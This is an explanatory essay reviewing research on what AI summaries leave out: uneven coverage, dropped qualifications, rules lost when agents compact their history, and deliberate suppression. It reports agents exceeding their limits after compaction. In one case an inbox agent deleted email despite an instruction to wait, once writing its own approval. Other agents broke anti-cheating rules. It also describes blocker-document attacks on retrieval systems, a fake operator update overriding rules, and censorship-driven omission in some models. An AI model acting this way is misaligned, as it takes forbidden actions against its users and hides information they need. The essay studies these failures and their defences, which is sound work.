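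Over the two days, each group's differences average out to zero, so Coverage Parity is 0. If Tuesday's brief had leaned the same way as Monday's, Equal Coverage would still have been 0.20 on each day, but Coverage Parity would also have been 0.20. Coverage Parity therefore detects a lean that persists across briefs, but doesn't measure how skewed the coverage was for a reader who saw only Monday's.

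Both measures count how much of the summary a document supports, rather than how much of the document the summary conveys. If a document's one vital fact gets one sentence in a ten-sentence summary, the document's coverage is only about 0.1. What counts as even also depends on how much the documents repeat each other. If the six documents in favour all make one point and the two against both make another, Equal Coverage is zero, meaning even, when each side gets half the sentences. If all eight make different points, it is zero when the six get three quarters of the sentences.

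Li and colleagues measured how evenly three small models summarised product reviews and tweets, and then tuned the models to be more even. They generated three summaries for each set of documents: one from the full set, one after removing 10% of the documents from the group that the first summary had covered most, and one after doing the same to the group it had covered least. The most even summary served as the good example for tuning, and the least even as the bad one. Averaged over three datasets, Coverage Parity, which measures a consistent lean across summaries, fell by 62% to 73%, depending on the model. Equal Coverage, which measures unevenness within individual summaries, fell by only 12% to 21%.

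They also tried a prompt that asked for a summary that reflected the mix of groups in the documents. This improved both measures but could make the summaries worse. With Google's Gemma 2, an AI judge comparing relevance preferred the ordinary summaries by about 51 percentage points.

### Qualifications and limits

A summary can also keep a finding and drop the words that limit it. Suppose customs records show that fuel deliveries to two of five border garrisons rose in February, and a model summarises this as "fuel deliveries to the garrisons are rising". The model has only left out details, but its summary overstates the evidence.

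Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models, for generalised conclusions. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it called the drug safe although the original conclusion hadn't mentioned safety.

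Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries that had one, out of 100, after a plain request and after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
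| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study it roughly doubled the odds, although the confidence interval is wide, from 1.11 to 3.26 times. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that this resembles how people who try not to think of something think of it more. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, but people who use a chatbot's website often can't change this setting.

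Experts generalised less than the models did when summarising 100 full medical articles. Their summaries, written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, were not significantly more general than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of a generalised conclusion. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If a third of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, about 71% of the models' summaries would, which is roughly double.

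Some of the changes the study counts are harmless and would mislead few readers. In one example, a summary says caffeinated coffee "does not" significantly increase extra heartbeats, where the abstract said it "did not". But the most frequent change does matter: a quantified claim became an unquantified one, as in the garrison example. The researchers didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, only whether they went beyond the text.

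The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Current models may still have the problem, since most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with 41 generalised summaries out of 100. It was still a research preview at the time, and the researchers think this fits their theory that tuning for helpfulness causes the problem. One model is weak evidence for that, and the theory doesn't explain why Claude did comparatively well.

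### Facts stated once or in the wrong place

The decisive reason for a court ruling may appear in one sentence in the middle of 60 pages. Elaraby and Litman tested whether summaries keep such sentences, using 1,049 legal cases from the Canadian database CanLII and 40 computer graphics papers. Annotators had marked the sentences that make the argument. In the legal cases, these sentences make up less than 8% of the text but about two thirds of the summaries written by people, so a summariser has to find a small amount of important material in a lot of background.

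GPT-4o split each important argument into single facts, and an AI judge marked each fact as covered, missing or misstated in the summary. Eight openly available models wrote the summaries. Between 28% and 56% of the facts were missing, depending on the model, the judge and the collection, while fewer than 6% were misstated. Missing facts outnumbered misstated ones by at least about eight to one in every comparison. Omissions also far outnumbered hallucinations in the review of medical chart summaries mentioned earlier.

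These were small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger ones generally left out less. The prompt also specified only a length, with no purpose, so it gave no sign that the reader wanted arguments. A frontier model with a better prompt would probably leave out less, though the study doesn't show how much less.

The results on the legal cases may overstate people's advantage over models. Human summaries scored about 0.98 for coverage and the best model about 0.73, averaged over arguments rather than facts. The important arguments seem to have been the ones that the human summaries contained, which would make a score near 1 almost automatic. For the graphics papers, annotators had rated each sentence's relevance separately, and the human summaries scored 0.81 or 0.84, depending on the judge. The best model was within 0.04 of them.

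The models drew most heavily on the beginning and end of their input. In the legal cases, coverage also tended to be lower when the important arguments came later, but the link was weak, with even the strongest correlation (−0.37) accounting for only about 14% of the variation. This kind of correlation measures a steady decline from start to finish, so it can miss a dip in the middle. The graphics papers showed no consistent link. The human summaries of those papers also drew mostly on the beginning and end, where authors tend to put their main claims. Summaries that favour those places can leave out important facts that appear elsewhere in the source, and many of the analyst's sources weren't written to be summarised.

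Coverage depended on the kind of content as well as its position. In the legal cases, the models covered conclusions better than the questions before the court or the judge's reasons. The gap remained after controlling for the length and position of the arguments. A reader of such summaries would usually learn who won but might not learn why, and without the reasons couldn't tell whether the ruling applies to another case.

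### Effects on readers

Omissions matter because they can affect what readers believe and do. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries changed their sources in ways that might mislead people. Four fairly small or old models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary also resembled the first third of the source clearly more than the middle third.

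Most of the changes were to or from neutral. The most common change was from negative to neutral in the interviews and from positive to neutral in the reviews. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 4% for any model. Some changes may reflect the labelling rather than the summary. In the paper's example, a customer lists what he likes and dislikes about a tablet and says he is disappointed and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled this review neutral and its summary negative. According to the summary, though, he liked the customisation, found the storage inadequate and is returning the tablet, which seems a fair account of his verdict.

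The study didn't test any readers. Its argument that these changes affect people relies on older psychology, mainly Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 finding that people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. The researchers say they hope to run a study with users later. The inference is reasonable, but people in a framing experiment get the same facts in different words, whereas a summary may leave facts out altogether. The effect could be larger, because the reader can't recover what was left out, or smaller, if the reader checks other sources, and these results can't show which.

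The same study also tested 18 remedies and found that fixing one problem tended to worsen another. One method summarised the beginning, middle and end of each text separately and joined the results. With Llama 3 on the Amazon reviews, this made the summaries resemble the whole text more closely, but the share that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. A prompt that warned the model not to omit any portion of the text raised that share to 22.9%.

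### Selecting content before writing

Some more promising remedies take the selection away from the model that writes. Padmakumar and colleagues had a model break each article into short key points, then used a mathematical rule to pick a varied subset, and then had the model write the summary from those points alone. The rule is a determinantal point process. It makes the probability of picking a set of points $A$ proportional to a determinant:

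$$P(A) \propto \det(L_A)$$

where $L_A$ is a table of how similar each point in the set is to each other point. For two points with similarity $s$, where 1 means identical, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. Two near-duplicates with $s = 0.9$ get 0.19, and two almost unrelated points with $s = 0.1$ get 0.99, so the rule is about five times as likely to pick the unrelated pair. Five reprints of an agency story would thus count for little more than one, and a single local report that says something different would have a good chance.

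The researchers tested this on 245 news events with ten articles each. They measured coverage as the share of prepared questions that a summary answered correctly. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o pick the key points:

| Model that wrote the summary | One step | GPT-4o picks the points | Diversity rule picks the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 58% |
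| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 54% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 34% | 37% |

For three of the four models, most of the gain came from making selection a separate step, regardless of who or what did the selecting. The diversity rule added a few more points. The gain was smallest for GPT-4o, which did best of the four in one step, so newer models may benefit less. Claude's summaries also differed in length between the methods, which may account for part of its gain. Even the best result left about 40% of the questions unanswered.

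Separate selection also gives the analyst a list of key points and a record of which ones the rule rejected. But because the rule favours points that differ from the rest, it may well pick a false claim that appears in only one unreliable article out of ten, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that their method ignores how reliable a source is. The rule also can't tell an important exception from an irrelevant one. A second version, which weights each point by its relevance to a stated request, raised GPT-4o's coverage of questions relevant to that request from 64% to 70%. All the tests used one collection of news stories, and an AI judge did the marking, although it agreed with human annotators in 86% to 95% of the cases checked.

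Aghaebe and colleagues also separate selection from writing, but they try to preserve disagreement rather than variety. Their test material is film reviews. A model records whether each review is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film, such as plot and pacing. A formula then finds the set of verdicts $\omega$ that is closest to all the reviewers' opinions $K_1, \dots, K_n$ taken together:

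$$K^{*} = \arg\min_{\omega} f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

$d$ measures how far a set of verdicts disagrees with one reviewer, and $f$ combines these distances into one number. If several sets tie, the method averages them. A language model turns the result into prose only after these steps.

The paper presents this as a compromise that avoids simple majority voting, but whether it does depends on $f$. Suppose nine critics praise a film's plot and one pans it. If $f$ adds up the distances, the closest verdict is "positive", as in a vote. If $f$ takes the largest distance, "positive" and "negative" tie, because each completely contradicts at least one critic, and their average is neutral. A reader couldn't tell from either answer that the critics split nine to one.

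An AI judge scored how well the summaries preserved contrasts between reviewers, on a scale of 1 to 10. Merging the opinions first helped the weakest models a lot, compared with an elaborate prompt that had the model combine all the reviews itself. The score of Llama's 3-billion-parameter model rose from 1.2 to 6.4, and that of its 8-billion-parameter model from 3.3 to 6.8. Merging first made little difference to two Qwen models, and GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.4 at best. So a strong model may handle disagreement better when it is given the reviews themselves, and merging first is mainly useful to someone who has to use a small model.

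The list of aspects also limits what the summary can include. If sound isn't on the list, the summary will leave out a critic's complaint about it, even if it is the critic's main complaint and the writing model is very good. Film reviews tend to cover the same few topics, but documents about a border region don't, so an analyst who fixed the list in advance would miss whatever she hadn't thought to put on it.

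## What AI agents lose when they summarise their own history

So far the analyst's pipeline has run once, in a fixed order. She could instead give the whole job to an agent, which searches, reads and writes by itself over hundreds of steps. On a long job, most agents have to summarise their earlier work and continue from that summary. Anything the summary leaves out can change what the agent does next, as well as what she reads at the end. The summary can even leave out her instructions, including those about what the brief must contain.

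### How compaction works

*Slipstream* (2026) describes the loop that most agents run. The language model reasons about its history, calls a tool such as a search engine, and receives the result. The software adds the reasoning, the call and the result to the history, then sends the whole history back to the model for the next step.

An agent's history can't keep growing forever, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and large models now have windows of about a million tokens. Accuracy also tends to fall as the history gets longer, even when all the relevant information is still in it, so developers often shorten the history well before the window is full.

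The usual method is context compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, normally a summary. It starts when the token count reaches a threshold. The default is 90% of the context window in Inspect, the model-testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The agent pauses while a model, usually the one it already runs on, writes the summary, and then carries on. Inspect's default prompt asks for the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context to preserve. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps. The agent can recover it only by coming across it again, for example in a file.

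Developers can't always see what a summary has dropped. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says they can write their own summarising prompt if the default summary drops something a later turn needs, but they have to notice the loss first. OpenAI returns the compacted history encrypted and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers can't read it to look for gaps.

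### Rules lost in a single compaction

In *Governance Decay* (2026), Shiyang Chen tested whether agents still obey a rule after compaction. Each test session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then worked through ordinary tasks until the history was long enough to compact, and finally received a request that broke the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's action, in this case the recipient's address, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had complied. Chen defines the damage as

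$$\Delta = v(M, [C(H); r]) - v(M, [H; r])$$

where $v$ is the probability that model $M$ breaks the rule, $H$ is the history containing it, $C(H)$ is the compacted history and $r$ is the request. Only the compaction differs between the two terms.

The main experiment tested nine rules on seven models, with 1,323 sessions across all conditions. No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for GLM-5.1. Models that had never seen the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction removed roughly two thirds of the rule's effect. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's rate was 59% after compaction and 37% without any rule. Each of those figures comes from only 27 sessions,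 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Whether the agents followed the rule depended on whether it survived the summary. An AI judge checked 405 compacted histories from five of the models, including some sessions with added text meant to push the rule out. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. A further test on GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence that the missing rule was the cause. GLM never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, but never did so after Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

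Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using five of the rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 sessions for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half the sessions. The agent also matters, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Chen therefore goes a little too far in concluding that only the summariser drives the failure. But the summariser made the larger difference, so testing an agent with one summariser reveals little about how it will behave with another.

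Shorter summaries lost more rules. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of summaries kept the rule and the agents broke it in 7% of sessions. With a limit of 15 words, 23% kept it and violations rose to 28%. Fifteen words is hardly enough to state the task, and Chen deliberately used a tight limit in the main experiment too, so the 30% figure shouldn't be taken as typical. Text the agent reads during a task can also bias what its summary drops.

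Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or writing emails only in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Models have learned in training to refuse many requests that would break these general norms, so they often refuse even when the summary has lost the rule. A spending limit appears only in the history, and so do the analyst's instructions. No model has learned in training that it must check the local-language press before reporting a quiet day in her brief.

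### Longer histories and the inbox test

Chen's histories were short, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used histories of about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for one model. They inserted one of 15 instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and checked whether it was still present after compaction. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. The average rises to about 23% without two cruder methods that don't have a language model write a summary and that kept almost nothing.

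The results varied widely with the prompt and the kind of history. In long research sessions, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the user's constraints when the prompt had a section for them, compared with 26% under a more general prompt. But in long chats, it kept only 7% with the first prompt and 28% with the general one. The researchers had built each chat history by joining many separate conversations, an average of about 128 for the 100,000-token versions, so these histories may be harder than most real chats. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6%.

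Length seems to be a large part of the problem. The summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, and at 100,000 they were on average 182 times shorter than what they replaced. The best retention was about 90% for 10,000-token histories, and it fell as histories got longer. The summaries were also more likely to drop instructions near the start, where people usually give them. With one model and prompt, they kept 36% of the instructions in the first message and 80% of those in the last message before compaction.

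A long history can weaken an instruction even without compaction. In one test, the researchers let a model act freely after a long history and counted how often it followed the instruction. It did so 73% of the time with the full history and 32% after compaction, compared with 28% when it was given no instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary raised compliance to nearly 100%. So the instruction had already lost some of its effect in the full history, and compaction removed almost all of the rest.

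The inbox experiment imitates an incident from February 2026, in which an AI alignment director at Meta reported that an agent had started deleting her email despite an instruction to confirm first. Wang and colleagues gave a gpt-oss-120b agent an inbox of 460 messages, too large to read without a compaction, and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before the compaction in any session. Afterwards, when sent a message such as "Keep going", it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the message also repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. In one of them, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it.

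These 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be. Five of the 20 summaries had kept the instruction.

### Why task scores can stay the same

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agents often don't get worse at their work despite losing this much to compaction. They gave agents long technical tasks and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, did worse on one of the three benchmarks, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from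 260,000 tokens upwards.

This evidence comes from very few tasks: three research papers to replicate, two computer programs to rebuild, and six training tasks, each pairing a small model with a test to train it for. The researchers ran each set-up twice, and the training results varied too much to support a conclusion.

The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely, with Claude's summaries leaving out 0.5 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's leaving out 2.7. Some of the rise over a run may reflect which models were still compacting, since Claude compacted far less often than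 the other two.

Repeated compaction would cause a decline in any case, because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule. Small losses therefore build up from round to round, as they do across the steps of a pipeline. In Chen's test with repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

The scores can stay level because they measure the finished product. An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, which also show much of what remains to be done, but not that the user had forbidden internet access. Breaking such a rule may even raise the score, since copying a working program is easier than writing one. When Salle and colleagues gave zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions increased, from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compactions to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Longer runs have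 more compactions but also give the agent more time to break rules, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the fall.

Real coding sessions show a similar split. The researchers took 44 sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summaries dropped 19% of them. They dropped 6 of the 96 constraints on what to build (6%), but 14 of the 39 on how to work (36%), such as pausing for review between stages. They also dropped 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. A second AI judge put the overall loss at 24.5%, with the same gap between constraints on what to build and how to work.

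This is much better than the 17% retention that Wang and colleagues measured, probably in part because they put their instructions at the start of very long histories and used mainly smaller models. For the analyst, the overall rate matters less than the difference between instructions about what to produce and instructions about how to work. A summary would probably keep "write a two-page brief on the border region" but would be more likely to lose "don't rely on the ministry's figures without a second source". The analyst couldn't detect that loss from the brief's length or subject, since both would still be right.

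### How often the loss causes harm

Losing a rule does harm only if the agent later has occasion to break it. Chen created that occasion in every session, so those results show how dangerous the loss is but not how often it matters. Salle and colleagues looked at what agents did after each compaction in their own runs. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a preserved one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but either difference could be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that dropping rules caused the violations. Of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule, 10 had done so before the first compaction.

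A missing rule can change an agent's behaviour, but nobody has yet shown how often this happens in ordinary work. The rate will depend on the rule. Instructions about sources would apply to almost every step of the analyst's job, so losing them would be more likely to cause a problem than losing a rule about email would be for someone whose agent rarely sends any.

### Re-inserting protected text

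If a summary might drop a rule, the software can store the rule separately. Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, copies the rules into a protected store, puts them back word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are present. In the main experiment, this brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. It added about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test of permitted actions, they completed 99% with protected text and 90% when the rule was part of the full history.

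Chen also reports that the method failed when a recent message posed as an update from the operator, the organisation running the agent, and claimed to replace the protected rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules only reduced them to 10%. The model receives both the genuine rule and the false update as text, and can't reliably identify who wrote each. Chen thinks a full solution needs a separate trusted channel for the operator. The inbox test is also a reminder that an agent may disobey a rule even when it is in the agent's context.

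The operator can protect a rule more simply by putting it in the system message, a set of standing instructions that some software exempts from compaction. In Chen's tests, rules placed there lost none of their effect. Keeping the first turn intact also worked, and keeping only the most recent turns was the worst of the four methods compared. But neither the system message nor an intact first turn would protect an instruction that the analyst adds halfway through the job.

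For those, the system has to recognise the instruction when it arrives. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) used a program that searched for typical command wording and re-inserted the rules it found. This closed only about half of the gap, because people also phrase rules as plain statements, such as "Drafts go to the desk head first", which contains no "must" or "never". Labelling the rules before compression closed the rest of the gap.

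Wang and colleagues had a small language model read every user message and add any lasting instruction to a register, which the software appended after the summary. The register captured between 90% and 95% of the instructions. Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint worked less well. In the chat histories, that request raised retention from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another, compared with 90% for the register. The reported results for the register cover only the inserted instructions, which were fairly easy to recognise because they began with "For the rest of this session". It is unclear how well the register would capture the vaguer instructions people really give.

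All these methods protect only text that someone has identified as important in advance. This works for rules but not for evidence, which may only prove important later. Suppose the agent reads early on that a haulage firm has changed its name, and 200 documents later finds the new name on a fuel contract. If a compaction in between dropped the name change, the agent has no reason to connect the contract with the firm's old name, and the analyst couldn't have asked it to protect a fact she didn't know.

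### Saving the full history

An alternative is to save the complete history. Salle and colleagues tested this by writing it to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Scores on the paper-replication tasks stayed about the same for the two models with million-token windows, but GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers don't report whether the file helped agents recover lost rules, where one would most expect it to help.

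It may not help much there either, because the agent has to decide to open the file. When a summary omits a rule, nothing in it shows that the rule existed, so the agent has no particular reason to look. Rereading the whole history at every step would solve this but bring back the problem that compaction exists to avoid.

The saved file is more useful to someone checking the agent's work. A person or another program can compare it with the summary to see which instructions and findings disappeared and at which compaction. Without the file, the summary may be the only remaining version. When the provider encrypts the compacted version, as OpenAI does, a developer can still save the original messages but can't read the compacted version to compare them, and can only test whether the agent still behaves as instructed.

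## Deliberate suppression of material

The losses described so far can happen without anyone intending them, but some people may want the analyst's brief to be incomplete. A haulage firm may not want to be linked to fuel deliveries to the border garrisons. It can't change her software, but it can publish web pages that her collector will pick up. The company that runs the pipeline controls the source list, the filter's rules and the prompt, and the developer of the language model controls how it was trained. The model selects what goes into the brief, so if its aims differed from hers, it could leave out material that worked against its own aims.

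### Outsiders who plant a document

An outsider can stop a system from answering a particular question by adding a single document to its collection. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this a blocker document in *Machine Against the RAG*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for retrieval followed by a language model, as in the analyst's pipeline. A blocker has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and contain text that makes the model decline to answer even though most of the other retrieved documents are genuine. The attacker wants the system to reply that it lacks information, or that an answer would be harmful or misleading. In the researchers' tests, the search returned the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions.

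The attacker in these tests could add and edit one document but couldn't see or remove anyone else's, and didn't know which models the system used. But the attacker could send the system questions and read its answers, and knew the exact wording of the question to block. That wording would be hard to predict if a user typed a new question each time. A daily brief is an easier target because the pipeline probably asks the same questions every morning.

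A refusal is also harder to catch than a false answer. It contains no claim to check, and language models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons. The analyst might not even see it, because a pipeline that runs 40 queries and writes up the answers may skip the one that was refused. Standard safety tests don't help, because models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable to the attack, which exploits their tendency to refuse.

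Later attacks need less access to the target system. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), the attacker can't probe the target repeatedly, so they develop the document on other models, on the theory that different models have learned to refuse similar things. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) covers what it calls soft failures, where the system doesn't openly refuse, which would be even harder to notice.

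Shafran and colleagues tried several defences, including filtering out unnatural text, rewording the question or the documents, and retrieving more documents at once. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* cites work on verifying the retrieved evidence and the answer. Verification should work better against false answers than against refusals, for the reason just given. Someone who suspects a blocker could remove the retrieved documents one at a time and ask again each time, but they would first have to notice that an answer was missing.

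Researchers have demonstrated blocking on test systems, but the motives are still hypothetical. Shafran and colleagues give the examples of a business hiding bad reviews and an employee hiding customer complaints, neither of which is a recorded case.

### What DeepSeek-R1 left out of its answers

Developers can suppress material across every system that uses their model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both, so the researchers could check whether a subject in the reasoning was missing from the answer.

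They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they also asked about 20 topics they considered safe, such as global warming and the blockage of the Suez Canal. They split each topic into keywords and calculated

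$$\text{relevance score} = \frac{\text{topic keywords in the answer}}{\text{topic keywords in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

A score of zero means that the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer used none of its keywords.

R1 openly refused on 12 topics (1.9%), returning the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and a blank for the other eight. On another 72 topics (11.1%), it produced reasoning and an answer, but the relevance score was zero. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these 72 of the 84 failures. Neither kind of failure occurred on the 20 comparison topics.

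The losses were most common for legal institutions, politics and ideology, and history, where they affected about a quarter of the topics. There were none for technology and science or for the environment and rural issues. R1 dropped the subject more often when asked about specific events than about general issues. Most of the answers that scored zero concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

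In a second comparison, to find which words R1 left out or used less, the researchers gave its reasoning to V3, another DeepSeek model, and treated V3's reply as the answer one would expect from that reasoning. On general issues, R1 used the word "government" less often than V3 for 77 topics and more often for 29. On specific events, it used "media" less often for 25 topics and more often for 6, and "oversight" less often for 18 and more often for 5. "Transparency" and "fact" were among the words most often missing altogether from its answers about events. But R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 for 49 general topics and less often for 17. The researchers note that this word is common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

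This second comparison is weaker. V3 was given only the reasoning, without the question, so it may have reviewed the text rather than answered from it. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which one would expect in a review. Some of the differences may therefore come from the method.

The zero scores are more convincing, but 20 comparison topics aren't many. Even if R1 dropped safe topics just as often, at 11.1%, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases among 20. The keyword count is also crude, because it treats a synonym as an omission but gives a positive score to an answer that names the topic once and says nothing useful about it. And it can't detect anything R1 had already left out of its reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suspect this happened with history, where the reasoning and the answers matched well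 despite the high rate of suppression.

### Comparing models from different countries

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' answers. Some of these answers contained made-up claims, and others left facts out. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date.

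Newer models differ widely, even within China. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts. They then did the same with 50 factual statements critical of China, for example that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often the response conveyed the claim without toning it down:

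| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | US | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 did about as well as Gemini, so the developer's country is a poor predictor of how any single model will perform. Part of Kimi's gap came from a content filter used by its provider, Moonshot, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer.

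Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions of each request. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The figures for four American models were 22.9%, 0% and 0.3%. In one case, Kimi K2.6 explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't do so for Chinese cities. General caution can't explain this gap, since a cautious model would have refused both requests.

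The Chinese models refused less selectively when asked in Chinese, but they deflected more. They pointed users to official channels or gave heavily qualified replies in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A count of refusals would miss these replies too. The study tested help with political tasks, not news summaries, so it doesn't measure how much the same models would leave out of the analyst's brief.

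### Why missing content doesn't prove intent

Chinese law gives developers a reason to suppress material. According to Pan and Xu, rules from 2023 prohibit AI content that undermines national unity or harms the country's image, and require a security assessment before a public release. The think tank CEIAS reports that 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. The regulator has said that companies strengthened their filters for sensitive content during a 2025 campaign. Some of the suppression is therefore deliberate by the regulator's own account, but that doesn't explain why any particular answer leaves out a particular fact.

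A model may also omit material because its training data lacked it. Chinese websites carry little about protests because censors have removed it, so a model trained on them may never have learned the facts, even if its developer didn't intend to hide them. American models seem to show a related effect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which their developers have no obvious reason to want.

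Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in both languages. The models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. But I expect a model that lacks a fact to lack it in both languages, so the test can't rule out gaps in the data.

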